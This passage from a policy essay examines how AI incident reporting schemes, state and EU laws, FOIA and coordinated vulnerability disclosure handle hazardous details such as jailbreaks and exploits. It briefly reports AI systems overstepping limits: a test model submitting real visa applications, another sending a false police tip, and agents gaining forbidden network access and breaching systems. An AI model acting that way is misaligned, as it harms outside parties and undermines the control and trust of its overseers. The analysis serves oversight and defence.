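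The hub would use tiered access. Only government agencies could see sensitive specifications of AI systems. The public would get some of the data, often in less detail than the government gets. Contributors might get earlier or more complete access than the public if they let the hub share redacted, anonymous versions of their own incidents with other contributors. A company that refused to share would lose its early access.

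This exchange gives companies a reason to take part, but its safeguards are limited. The proposal guarantees the secrecy of "sensitive AI systems specifications", but hazardous details can fall outside that category. A jailbreak, for example, contains no specification of the model it defeats. Croxton and colleagues also want contributors to exchange threat vectors, the routes that attacks take. Whoever redacts the reports would have to decide how much of each route to leave in, and the proposal gives no criteria for doing so.

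It also does not vet contributors. Since the public may report, an attacker could file a minor incident and ask for early access to everyone else's reports. MITRE's incident-sharing scheme at least considers an organization for membership before sending it data. A company could exploit the hub less seriously by submitting a nearly empty report, because the forms are meant to require as little as possible.

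Croxton and colleagues want the hub to share as much data as possible to build public trust, but they set no date for releasing restricted details and name nobody outside the hub who could challenge a redaction. An outside reviewer matters more here than in Ortega's regime, since the hub promises the public some access and readers could not tell whether a record lacked detail because of the original report or because of redaction. A withholding notice on each record would solve most of that problem with little effort.

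### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum already shares some hazardous details privately. Its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026 divide the material into three categories:

- Vulnerabilities and weaknesses are exploitable flaws in a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- Threats concern attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, and include attack routes and technical indicators.
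- Capabilities of concern could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with advanced hacking.

These categories cover much of what a government clearinghouse would want. But the Frontier Model Forum does not take part in mandatory incident reporting, and the slides don't describe any way for its material to reach the public later. When members learn of a jailbreak and repair their models, a hospital that relies on one of those models hears about it only if a member tells it.

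The forum advises governments not to design information-sharing systems that accidentally trigger a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, because if telling a competitor about a jailbreak started a reporting deadline, a company's lawyers might advise it to tell no one. The drawback is that a regulator may learn of a problem only after several developers have discussed it.

The forum also warns against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, which is hard to reconcile with Ortega's 24-hour deadline. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI needed weeks to correct its account, so a full report within a day would have been impossible. But a short alert was possible, and Hugging Face could have used one. A clearinghouse could ask for an alert within 24 hours and the analysis later. The early alert would contain little that needed redacting.

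### Federal measures from August to October 2026

The White House wrote a framework for overseeing the most powerful models but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, officials shared a draft with selected companies and received their edits. They presented the final version at a meeting in early August and did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies essentially had to rely on memory.

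Axios' sources reported that the final version had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that advanced models cause before release, although such an incident had just happened at Hugging Face. They were also unsure who would have access to the models or review them. Secrecy about an exploit can be justified because the details could help attackers, but a reporting procedure contains no such details. Withholding the procedure makes it harder for companies to comply and prevents outsiders from checking whether the government has any rule on hazardous details.

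In October the administration demanded disclosure after an incident at Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August.

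Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 and published a report the next day that did not name the affected systems. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts that the details came out almost immediately through a State Department official. A detail that several organizations know is hard to withhold for long, as with Modal's name in July, and the address of a public form would hardly help an attacker anyway.

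The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI), responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

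Even prompt reporting can leave a long gap between an incident and its disclosure, because the company must first notice the incident. Hoefer describes another Anthropic case, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring disclosure within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and notification.

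At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design the reporting process. Hoefer describes it as a way for AI labs to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Releasing a public version of those reports would require a separate decision, which a defense official may be less inclined than others to make. The Pentagon also routinely classifies information, and classification would keep incident records from most engineers.

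The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that does address the public. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Unlike the August framework, it is labeled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. The last three practices, "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly", form the reporting stage. According to Hoefer, the guidance also creates channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with the three agencies.

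The guidance applies to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition includes events that affect no one outside the company. It would probably have covered the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May. It excludes cases in which an attacker directs the agent, so it would not cover the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The task force also considers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

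A company that follows the guidance will produce a lot of hazardous detail. According to Hoefer, the practices call for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze the root cause and write a report after the event. Investigators need that material, so a company would have to keep it and prepare a separate version for the public.

How much detail each audience should get may depend on an incident's severity. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to set criteria for scoring severity, but they list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, one company may publish a full account of an event that another would describe in a sentence.

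The guidance advises companies to partner with independent external auditors and evaluators. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) explains that these would assess a company's controls and its monitoring of agents. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small organizations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not hire more established security firms. An auditor with full access could also check whether a public account left out anything important, as Wijk and colleagues did for OpenAI's redactions. The company and the auditor would have to agree on this check, because a review of controls does not automatically include it.

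### Liability and independence in November 2026

The October measures did not remove the legal risk of candid reporting that McGregor describes. Hoefer adds that a report showing what engineers knew, and when, could help a regulator or a prosecutor as much as a plaintiff. A company may therefore ask to withhold a passage as hazardous when it is mainly worried about a lawsuit, and a clearinghouse would need enough technical staff to judge whether the passage is actually hazardous.

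According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged federal agencies in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, possibly longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly thought existing standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information. The evidence for this is weak because Emergent is a software company, its account relies on an unnamed official, and it places the meeting both on a Thursday and on November 14, which was a Saturday.

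If the account is right, the task force was offering an incentive for reports that it had called obligatory five weeks earlier. That would fit the administration's general approach. The vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House presented an accord with the industry in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the relief as described would only be a recommendation to agencies. It would not stop customers from suing, and it includes no promise to keep a report confidential. Those protections depend on statutes and freedom-of-information rules.

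Confidentiality also depends on who works with the agency that receives the report. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST partly because companies trusted it as a neutral body. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the part of NIST that helped write the October guidance, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that sends the center an unpatched exploit may now wonder who else will read it. This relationship could also affect publication, because a White House that has praised an AI company might want to keep an embarrassing record restricted.

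NIST regards the rules for sharing as unfinished. In May, it brought together more than 400 people to discuss how to manage AI incidents. Its November 2 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), names incident information sharing as an area for further work.

Congress could settle some of these questions. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from lawsuits over technical threat data they share with the government or each other. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators urged Congress in early November to renew the law for another ten years. The law suits indicators of compromise well, but it is less clear whether it would protect a transcript of an agent's reasoning, because Congress wrote it with human attackers in mind.

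New legislation would also have to address incidents that are never reported to an agency. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that AI agents had breached, and government testers. Existing reporting duties did not reliably lead to disclosure. A clearinghouse can redact only the reports it receives, so if an incident goes unreported, the AI companies and their victims still decide what becomes public.

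Satya Thallam, who co-wrote the hub proposal, argued in November that Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes the recent testing failures to faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. If he is right, publishing many of the lessons would do little to help attackers. For example, a clearinghouse could immediately publish a record that a company failed to restrict its agents' network access, because the advice to restrict it is already public.

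## Secrecy rules in current AI incident laws

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. Their laws set out what officials may keep from the public. The state laws protect whole reports from disclosure, including the parts that aren't hazardous.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their wording. SB 53 is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. The laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", roughly those in which an advanced model contributes to death, injury or catastrophic damage, or deceives its developer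 in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours in any of the three if lives are in imminent danger.

### California's exemption and annual summary

The incident reporting form under California's SB 53 has four entries: the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Completed forms go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can request state documents.

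The exemption covers every entry. If the break-in at the invented parcel carrier met the threshold, the office could refuse to release the date and the harm as well as the exact method. It could keep refusing even after every server had the fix, because the exemption has no end date. However, the exemption only lets the office turn down a request. SB 53 neither requires nor forbids the office to publish a warning on its own initiative.

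A stricter rule applies to models that a developer uses internally. The office must limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. This requirement appears in a paragraph on risk assessments, but read literally, it would also cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

Under SB 53, the office or the state's attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The list of recipients does not include private companies, so if a report described a flaw in another company's product, as with JFrog's Artifactory, the law would not explicitly allow the office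 to send it to the company that has to write the fix.

The public receives an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated information". The State of California's listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives January 1, 2027, as the first due date. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from disclosing.

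Under SB 53, a working exploit would presumably be omitted on public safety grounds. The office must omit trade secrets just as strictly, even when the information would help defenders and attackers could not use it. The law does not require the office to disclose that it omitted something or give the ground for doing so, so readers of the summary will not know whether information was withheld to protect the public or a company.

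Aggregation also works badly when there are few incidents. A summary of 200 incidents can give useful totals without identifying anyone, but if a summary covers only two, readers could identify both developers from the type of harm alone. The office would then have to choose between breaking anonymity and publishing almost nothing.

### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York's rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

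| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from public-records requests | The report | The report, including copies sent to other government bodies | The report, plus unredacted audits and auditors' notes |
| Who else may receive it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any government entity | Same as California |
| Weighing of risks before sharing | Required | Optional | Required |
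| First annual summary | January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Content beyond anonymous totals | None required | Anything the state considers relevant to the safety of advanced models | Same as New York |

The last row may matter most to engineers because New York and Illinois can use their summaries to explain a technical lesson, such as a common mistake in isolating test environments, while California's law mentions only anonymous totals. All three states have the same grounds for leaving information out.

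Illinois also has a redaction rule that comes close to requiring a withholding notice, lacking only a date for reviewing the redaction. When a developer publishes a document that the act requires, such as its safety framework, it may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. SB 53 contains nearly the same rule. Neither state applies the rule to its own annual summary, so the government does not have to explain its redactions there.

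From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The audit covers the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor should be able to object to an unnecessary redaction. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, which the audit does not cover.

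### Article 78 and the EU's Code of Practice

In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires officials to respect the confidentiality of this information to protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. *Recital 167* describes the article's aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among the authorities.

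Unlike SB 53, Article 78 explicitly preserves the authorities' power to issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore tell users of a product to install an update without publishing the report that revealed the flaw. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

The article also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. This protects companies against leaks, but it can prevent delayed publication. If the AI Office deletes an exploit when it closes a case, it cannot publish the exploit two years later, once it is harmless.

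Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a criticism that Article 78 favors companies over regulators, because a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence while officials may disclose information only if "strictly necessary". The second point seems to misread the article, which uses "strictly necessary" to limit the data authorities may request, not what they may disclose. The complaint about trade secrets is stronger, because Article 78 does not describe how officials should test such a claim.

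People can also request Commission documents under a separate EU regulation from 2001. The Commission may refuse in order to protect public security, commercial interests or an investigation, but it has to release the parts of a document that no exception covers. An overriding public interest in disclosure can outweigh the exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, but not the one for public security. The regulation is closer to a rule for hazardous details than anything in the state laws. Requests may yield little, though, because EU courts have let the Commission presume that entire files from some kinds of investigation are confidential.

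Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models when this is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and text that would make their safeguards less effective.

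The test about safeguards is fairly precise. For example, it would justify cutting a prompt that defeats a model's filters, but probably not an exploit for another company's server software. The promise to publish summaries does not cover incident reports, which go to the AI Office and should contain the chain of events and a root cause analysis. That is far more than California's short and plain statement. The AI Office's files may become even more detailed. Its officials can now seek technical records, examine models and question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

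### What the laws revealed about the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 produced no public account of the breach. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If it had met the threshold, the January 2027 summary would have had to present it anonymously and in aggregate, even though OpenAI had already published a technical report on it. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. They use essentially the same definition as SB 53, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

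OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the act required this, while Fischer and Presta consider it unclear. The public learned what happened next mainly from the press. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent formal requests for more. In a speech that day, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the companies.

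The public learned through the AI Act that a report existed and that officials wanted more information, but the description of the attack came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers.

The Commission has been willing to confirm whether it received a report. In September, a spokesperson said OpenAI had filed one about agents that allegedly took over a German website in May (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). The Commission also told Euractiv that it knew of another incident, "RubyGems", but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Such answers would not help an attacker, and they let outsiders see whether a company is reporting. A US state could likewise confirm whether it received a report while keeping the report confidential.

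### A federal clearinghouse under the Freedom of Information Act

California, Illinois and New York can each designate a federal reporting scheme as equivalent to their own, and a developer may then report under that scheme instead. New York would still require a copy of the report, but California and Illinois would not, so the only official record of an incident might be in a federal agency's files, where state exemptions do not apply.

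No federal statute establishes a clearinghouse for AI incidents. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found no system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behavior when they discover it (*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). An agency that set up a clearinghouse on its own authority would have to follow the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records.

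FOIA is in some ways a better starting point than the state laws. An agency may withhold only information covered by one of nine exemptions, and it must release the rest of the document if the exempt parts can reasonably be removed. It generally has to show how much it deleted and under which exemption. A requester who disagrees can sue, and the judge may read the full document in private. Four of the exemptions could apply to hazardous details.

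Exemption 1 reliably protects properly classified information, but most engineers could not read it.

Exemption 3 protects information that another federal statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts threat indicators that companies share with the government, and a 2022 law exempts the reports that operators of critical infrastructure must file about cyberattacks. An agency's promise of secrecy or a TLP:RED label does not count as a statute, so the agency must still release the document if no exemption applies.

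Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use it to withhold safety reports that an association of nuclear plant operators had provided voluntarily. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. A developer's incident report could often meet that test.

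Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects a company's interest in secrecy, which may last longer or end sooner than the danger to the public. A company could keep a harmless log private for decades, or lose protection for an exploit by describing it at a conference. The exemption is also poorly suited to a jailbreak that a student reports, since the student has no business to protect. It generally doesn't cover what government staff discover in their own tests either.

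Exemption 7 applies to records that an agency compiled for law enforcement, if releasing them would cause one of several listed harms. One is interference with enforcement proceedings, so the exemption could protect the evidence in a case against a hacker until the case ends. Another is danger to someone's life or physical safety, which an appeals court accepted in 2014 as a reason to withhold maps of the areas that would flood if dams on the Mexican border failed. The court read "law enforcement" broadly enough to include preventing attacks, which might help an agency such as the FBI or CISA use the exemption. NIST would have more difficulty because it writes standards and doesn't enforce laws against hackers or AI developers.

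### Milner and unclassified safety information

Agencies used to be able to withhold some hazardous details under Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". For 30 years, many courts also applied it to internal documents that could help someone break the law or evade regulations. Lawyers called this reading "High 2".

Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Puget Sound, requested data and maps showing how far apart the Navy had to keep the explosives stored there and how far an explosion might reach. The information was not classified, but the Navy refused to release it, arguing that it could help an attacker choose a target. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act covers only matters such as hiring, pay and work rules, so the Navy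 could not use it to withhold the data and maps.

The Court did not deny that the maps might be dangerous, and it noted that the government could classify such information, rely on another exemption or ask Congress for a new one. But under the decision, an agency cannot withhold an unclassified record solely because it is dangerous. If NIST staff discovered a prompt that got weapon instructions from a freely downloadable model, they could withhold their notes only by classifying them or by fitting them into an exemption written for some other purpose. Even before *Milner*, High 2 might not have covered a report from an outside developer, since it was meant for an agency's internal documents.

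Congress closed the gap for the military in December 2011 by letting the Secretary of Defense withhold unclassified information that would reveal weaknesses in military infrastructure, including information on explosives safety. The secretary must determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for withholding the information, and the public can request a copy of that determination. NIST has no equivalent power for AI incidents.

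A statute for AI incidents would need to name Exemption 3 explicitly, which FOIA has required of new secrecy laws since 2009. It would also have to describe the type of information closely enough to limit an agency's discretion, or leave it none. To protect hazardous details alone, it should apply to passages rather than whole reports, as the 2022 law on cyberattacks does not. Illinois has already written a usable test of uplift for another purpose: its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". A federal clause could read roughly as follows:

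> Under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, the agency may withhold a passage of an AI incident record if the passage would materially help a reader cause serious harm and is not publicly available in substantially similar form. The agency shall publish the reason for withholding it and the date of the next review, and shall release the passage when this condition no longer holds.

This wording would not let an agency hide a developer's name or a missed warning. It might still need a separate clause for trade secrets. Congress would also have to decide who could challenge the agency's estimate of the harm. The wording should also state that sending the passage to a software maker so it can fix its software does not end the protection.

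### Confidentiality, candor and shared lessons

Congress might have a reason to protect more than the hazardous passages. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* points out that developers hesitate to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure, and a report that a plaintiff can obtain through FOIA increases it. Where reporting is compulsory, a promise of confidentiality mostly affects how much the company writes. In a short and plain statement, the company can write that an agent "bypassed network restrictions" or explain how it did so, and a cautious lawyer will prefer the shorter version if outsiders may read it.

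The argument is stronger for voluntary reports, because a company can decide not to file one. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary exchanges with government, which can be informal and depend on both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. A developer might describe a worrying test result in such an exchange, but stop sharing such results if the agency published its notes.

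However, confidentiality makes incident reports less useful. Wei and Heim note that incident data can help people evaluate safeguards and estimate risks for insurance policies, but insurers cannot use reports they are not allowed to see. Other developers may also repeat the mistakes those reports describe.

GovAI, a research organization, recommends in its September 18 brief that governments test safe harbors, which would limit a company's legal liability for early and candid reports. IAPS also favors safe harbors. If a safe harbor works, a company has less to fear from publication and a weaker case for keeping the whole report secret. GovAI also recommends that governments ensure lessons reach the whole industry. The EU's rules do not currently require developers to share lessons routinely.

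Many lessons, such as a reminder to check that test tasks have valid solutions, contain no hazardous detail. New York and Illinois could put such advice in their annual summaries, but these go to the governor and legislators and may arrive more than a year after the incident.

GovAI also wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Agencies would then receive more descriptions of unfixed flaws and have more to protect. Anonymous summaries would also be more informative, since a developer is harder to identify among many incidents than among two.

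No one yet knows how much confidentiality improves reporting under these laws. SB 53 has exempted reports from public-records requests since January 2026, yet Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". A lack of reports could be due to the high reporting threshold just as easily as to a lack of candor.

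## Delayed publication of software vulnerabilities

California sets no end date for the secrecy of AI incident reports. Researchers who find a software flaw, by contrast, usually tell the maker privately and say at the start what day they will publish it. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, replaced a disorderly system. According to Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, some researchers used to publish flaws immediately, some makers denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered the consequences.

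### From private report to public detail

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since the late 1980s. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* outlines the main steps. For the invented parcel carrier, whose file server skipped a permission check, they would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher who finds the flaw reports it privately to the server's maker. If the maker does not answer, the researcher can ask CERT/CC for help.
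2. CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take the case and contacts the maker. The deadline runs from this first attempt at contact.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw and writes a fix.
4. The maker gives the flaw a CVE identifier, so that everyone who discusses it means the same flaw. CERT/CC does this if the maker cannot.
5. The maker releases the fix with an advisory that tells customers which versions to replace. CERT/CC publishes its own note, and the CVE record goes to the public list and the US National Vulnerability Database.
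6. The researcher publishes the technical details, sometimes with code that demonstrates the attack.

Until step 5, few people know about the flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets the center tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, refuses by default to tell third parties. Google Project Zero (2019), in answers last updated in July 2025, explains that such sharing raised the risk of leaks, slowed fixes and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A clearinghouse with tiered access would run the same risks.

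### Fixed deadlines

CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after they are first reported, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero allows 90 days, but *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on November 13 that the team would cut this to 30 days in two stages. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find.

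| | Deadline after the private report | Extra wait after a fix | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | Probably sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | None | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from January 1, 2027, 30 for severe flaws and 45 for others | 45 days; 30 from January 1, 2027 | 7 days |

Before they set deadlines, Project Zero's researchers had let software makers choose when flaws would be published for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, according to Google Project Zero, makers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it had reported with a 90-day deadline in time. Those figures come from the team that sets the deadlines. Some of the speed may also come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers report, since the team acknowledges that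 some makers put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

CERT/CC sets a fixed publication date because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the software's maker to act. It considers a 45-day deadline tough for a large organization to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help.

AI has weakened the case for long delays before publication. Silvanovich writes that attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw while the maker is still fixing it, and Anthropic reports more rediscovery. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with makers about whether each one is fixed. Its new policy relies almost entirely on dates, which a program can apply. A clearinghouse that expects thousands of reports would have the same reason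 to avoid negotiating each date.

The team is shortening the deadline in stages because makers warned that an impossible deadline might lead some of them to stop trying. It still allows rare exceptions. Google had extended 10 of 2,103 deadlines by July 2025, including one of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in processor chips.

### Early notice without technical detail

Since July 29, 2025, Project Zero has also been testing the early release of limited information about flaws. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) hoped this would help companies that build other firms' components into their own products. A phone maker, for instance, may not know that a chip supplier is preparing a fix that its phones will need. Willis promised that the notices would omit technical details, demonstration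 code and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw.

A typical entry shows that Google Project Zero reported a flaw in AMD's Radeon on October 9, 2026, with a deadline of January 7. On November 3, the team listed 44 open reports within their deadlines and six that were overdue. Five of the overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, three of them overdue since mid-June. This information was embarrassing for Google and of little use to an attacker. The trial has done less well on a measure Willis cared about, the time a fix takes to reach someone's device. For about four in five of the closed reports, the list gives the date of the first protected device as "Unknown".

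The notices may help attackers more than Willis expected. Of the 44 open reports, 25 concerned Apple's image codecs, the code that opens pictures. An attacker with an AI model that can search a program for flaws could tell from the list which code is likely to contain them, and such models have improved greatly since Willis wrote. But withholding the product's name also has a drawback. When OpenAI described the kind of product its agents had exploited in July 2026 but did not name Artifactory, administrators could not tell whether they were running it.

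### Studies of vendors and attackers

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found that vendors fix flaws faster when the public knows about them. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, they estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws, and more slowly on flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

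The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the group's data from 2001 to 2003 and questioned the belief that publicity speeds up fixes. A simple plot cannot settle the matter, because published flaws may differ from privately reported ones, for example in severity. But the age of the data is a weakness, because in 2003 most software did not update itself and few makers had a team waiting for reports.

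*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws given limited disclosure. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, although the total volume of attacks stayed about the same. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at once, presumably because defenders were busy. AI tools have since made it common for many flaws to come out at once.

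A later analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute covered 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, publishing exploit code before the patch gave attackers a head start and did not make companies fix the flaw more urgently. This is consistent with the findings of Arora and colleagues, who studied the disclosure of flaws rather than the release of working attacks. Makers seem to respond to the prospect of publicity, which a clearinghouse can create by naming the product and setting a firm date, while attackers benefit most from the code. The evidence therefore supports announcing a flaw early and withholding the exploit code at least until a fix exists.

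### Exploitation before and after a fix

It is now harder to decide how long to withhold details after a fix. In 2018, attackers began exploiting flaws an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average was one day before the patch, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates seven days before it for 2025. A few zero-days that attackers used for months can skew this average, so it does not mean that attackers exploit the typical flaw a week before its patch.

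Rapid7, a security company, found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Defenders are far slower, taking a median of 87 days to patch a known exploited flaw, according to a Moody's report (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

An attack in August 2026 shows how little skill or money it now takes to exploit newly published flaws. A single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server through two flaws that had been public for four days. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) cites a count by the security company GreyNoise of 395 compromised organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download.

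*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who thought in July that AI was helping research more than attacks. But an exploitation rate of 1% is not unusually low. By Rapid7's count, attackers exploited 0.8% of newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of 7 or higher in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

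AI has also made it easier to work out a flaw from its fix. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, wrote working exploits for already patched flaws when given only the CVE identifier and a reference to the code change. One exploit took less than a day and cost less than $2,000, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

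Project Zero and Anthropic drew different conclusions. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing details. Silvanovich dropped that wait, arguing that it gives users a false sense of secrecy when attackers can read the patch almost immediately. Anthropic shortened its wait but kept one to give users time to install the fix. For capable attackers, Silvanovich has the better argument. Project Zero adds that defenders lose more from missing details because they rarely have time to study patches as closely as attackers do. A wait may still slow attackers who lack such a model or do not know how to use one.

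This changes the earlier calculation for the parcel carrier, in which the added harm from publication fell gradually as users installed the patch. If the patch itself reveals the method, most of that added harm disappears the day the patch comes out. Unpatched users are still in danger, but the repository does little to protect them by withholding the details.

### The Mythos Preview disclosures

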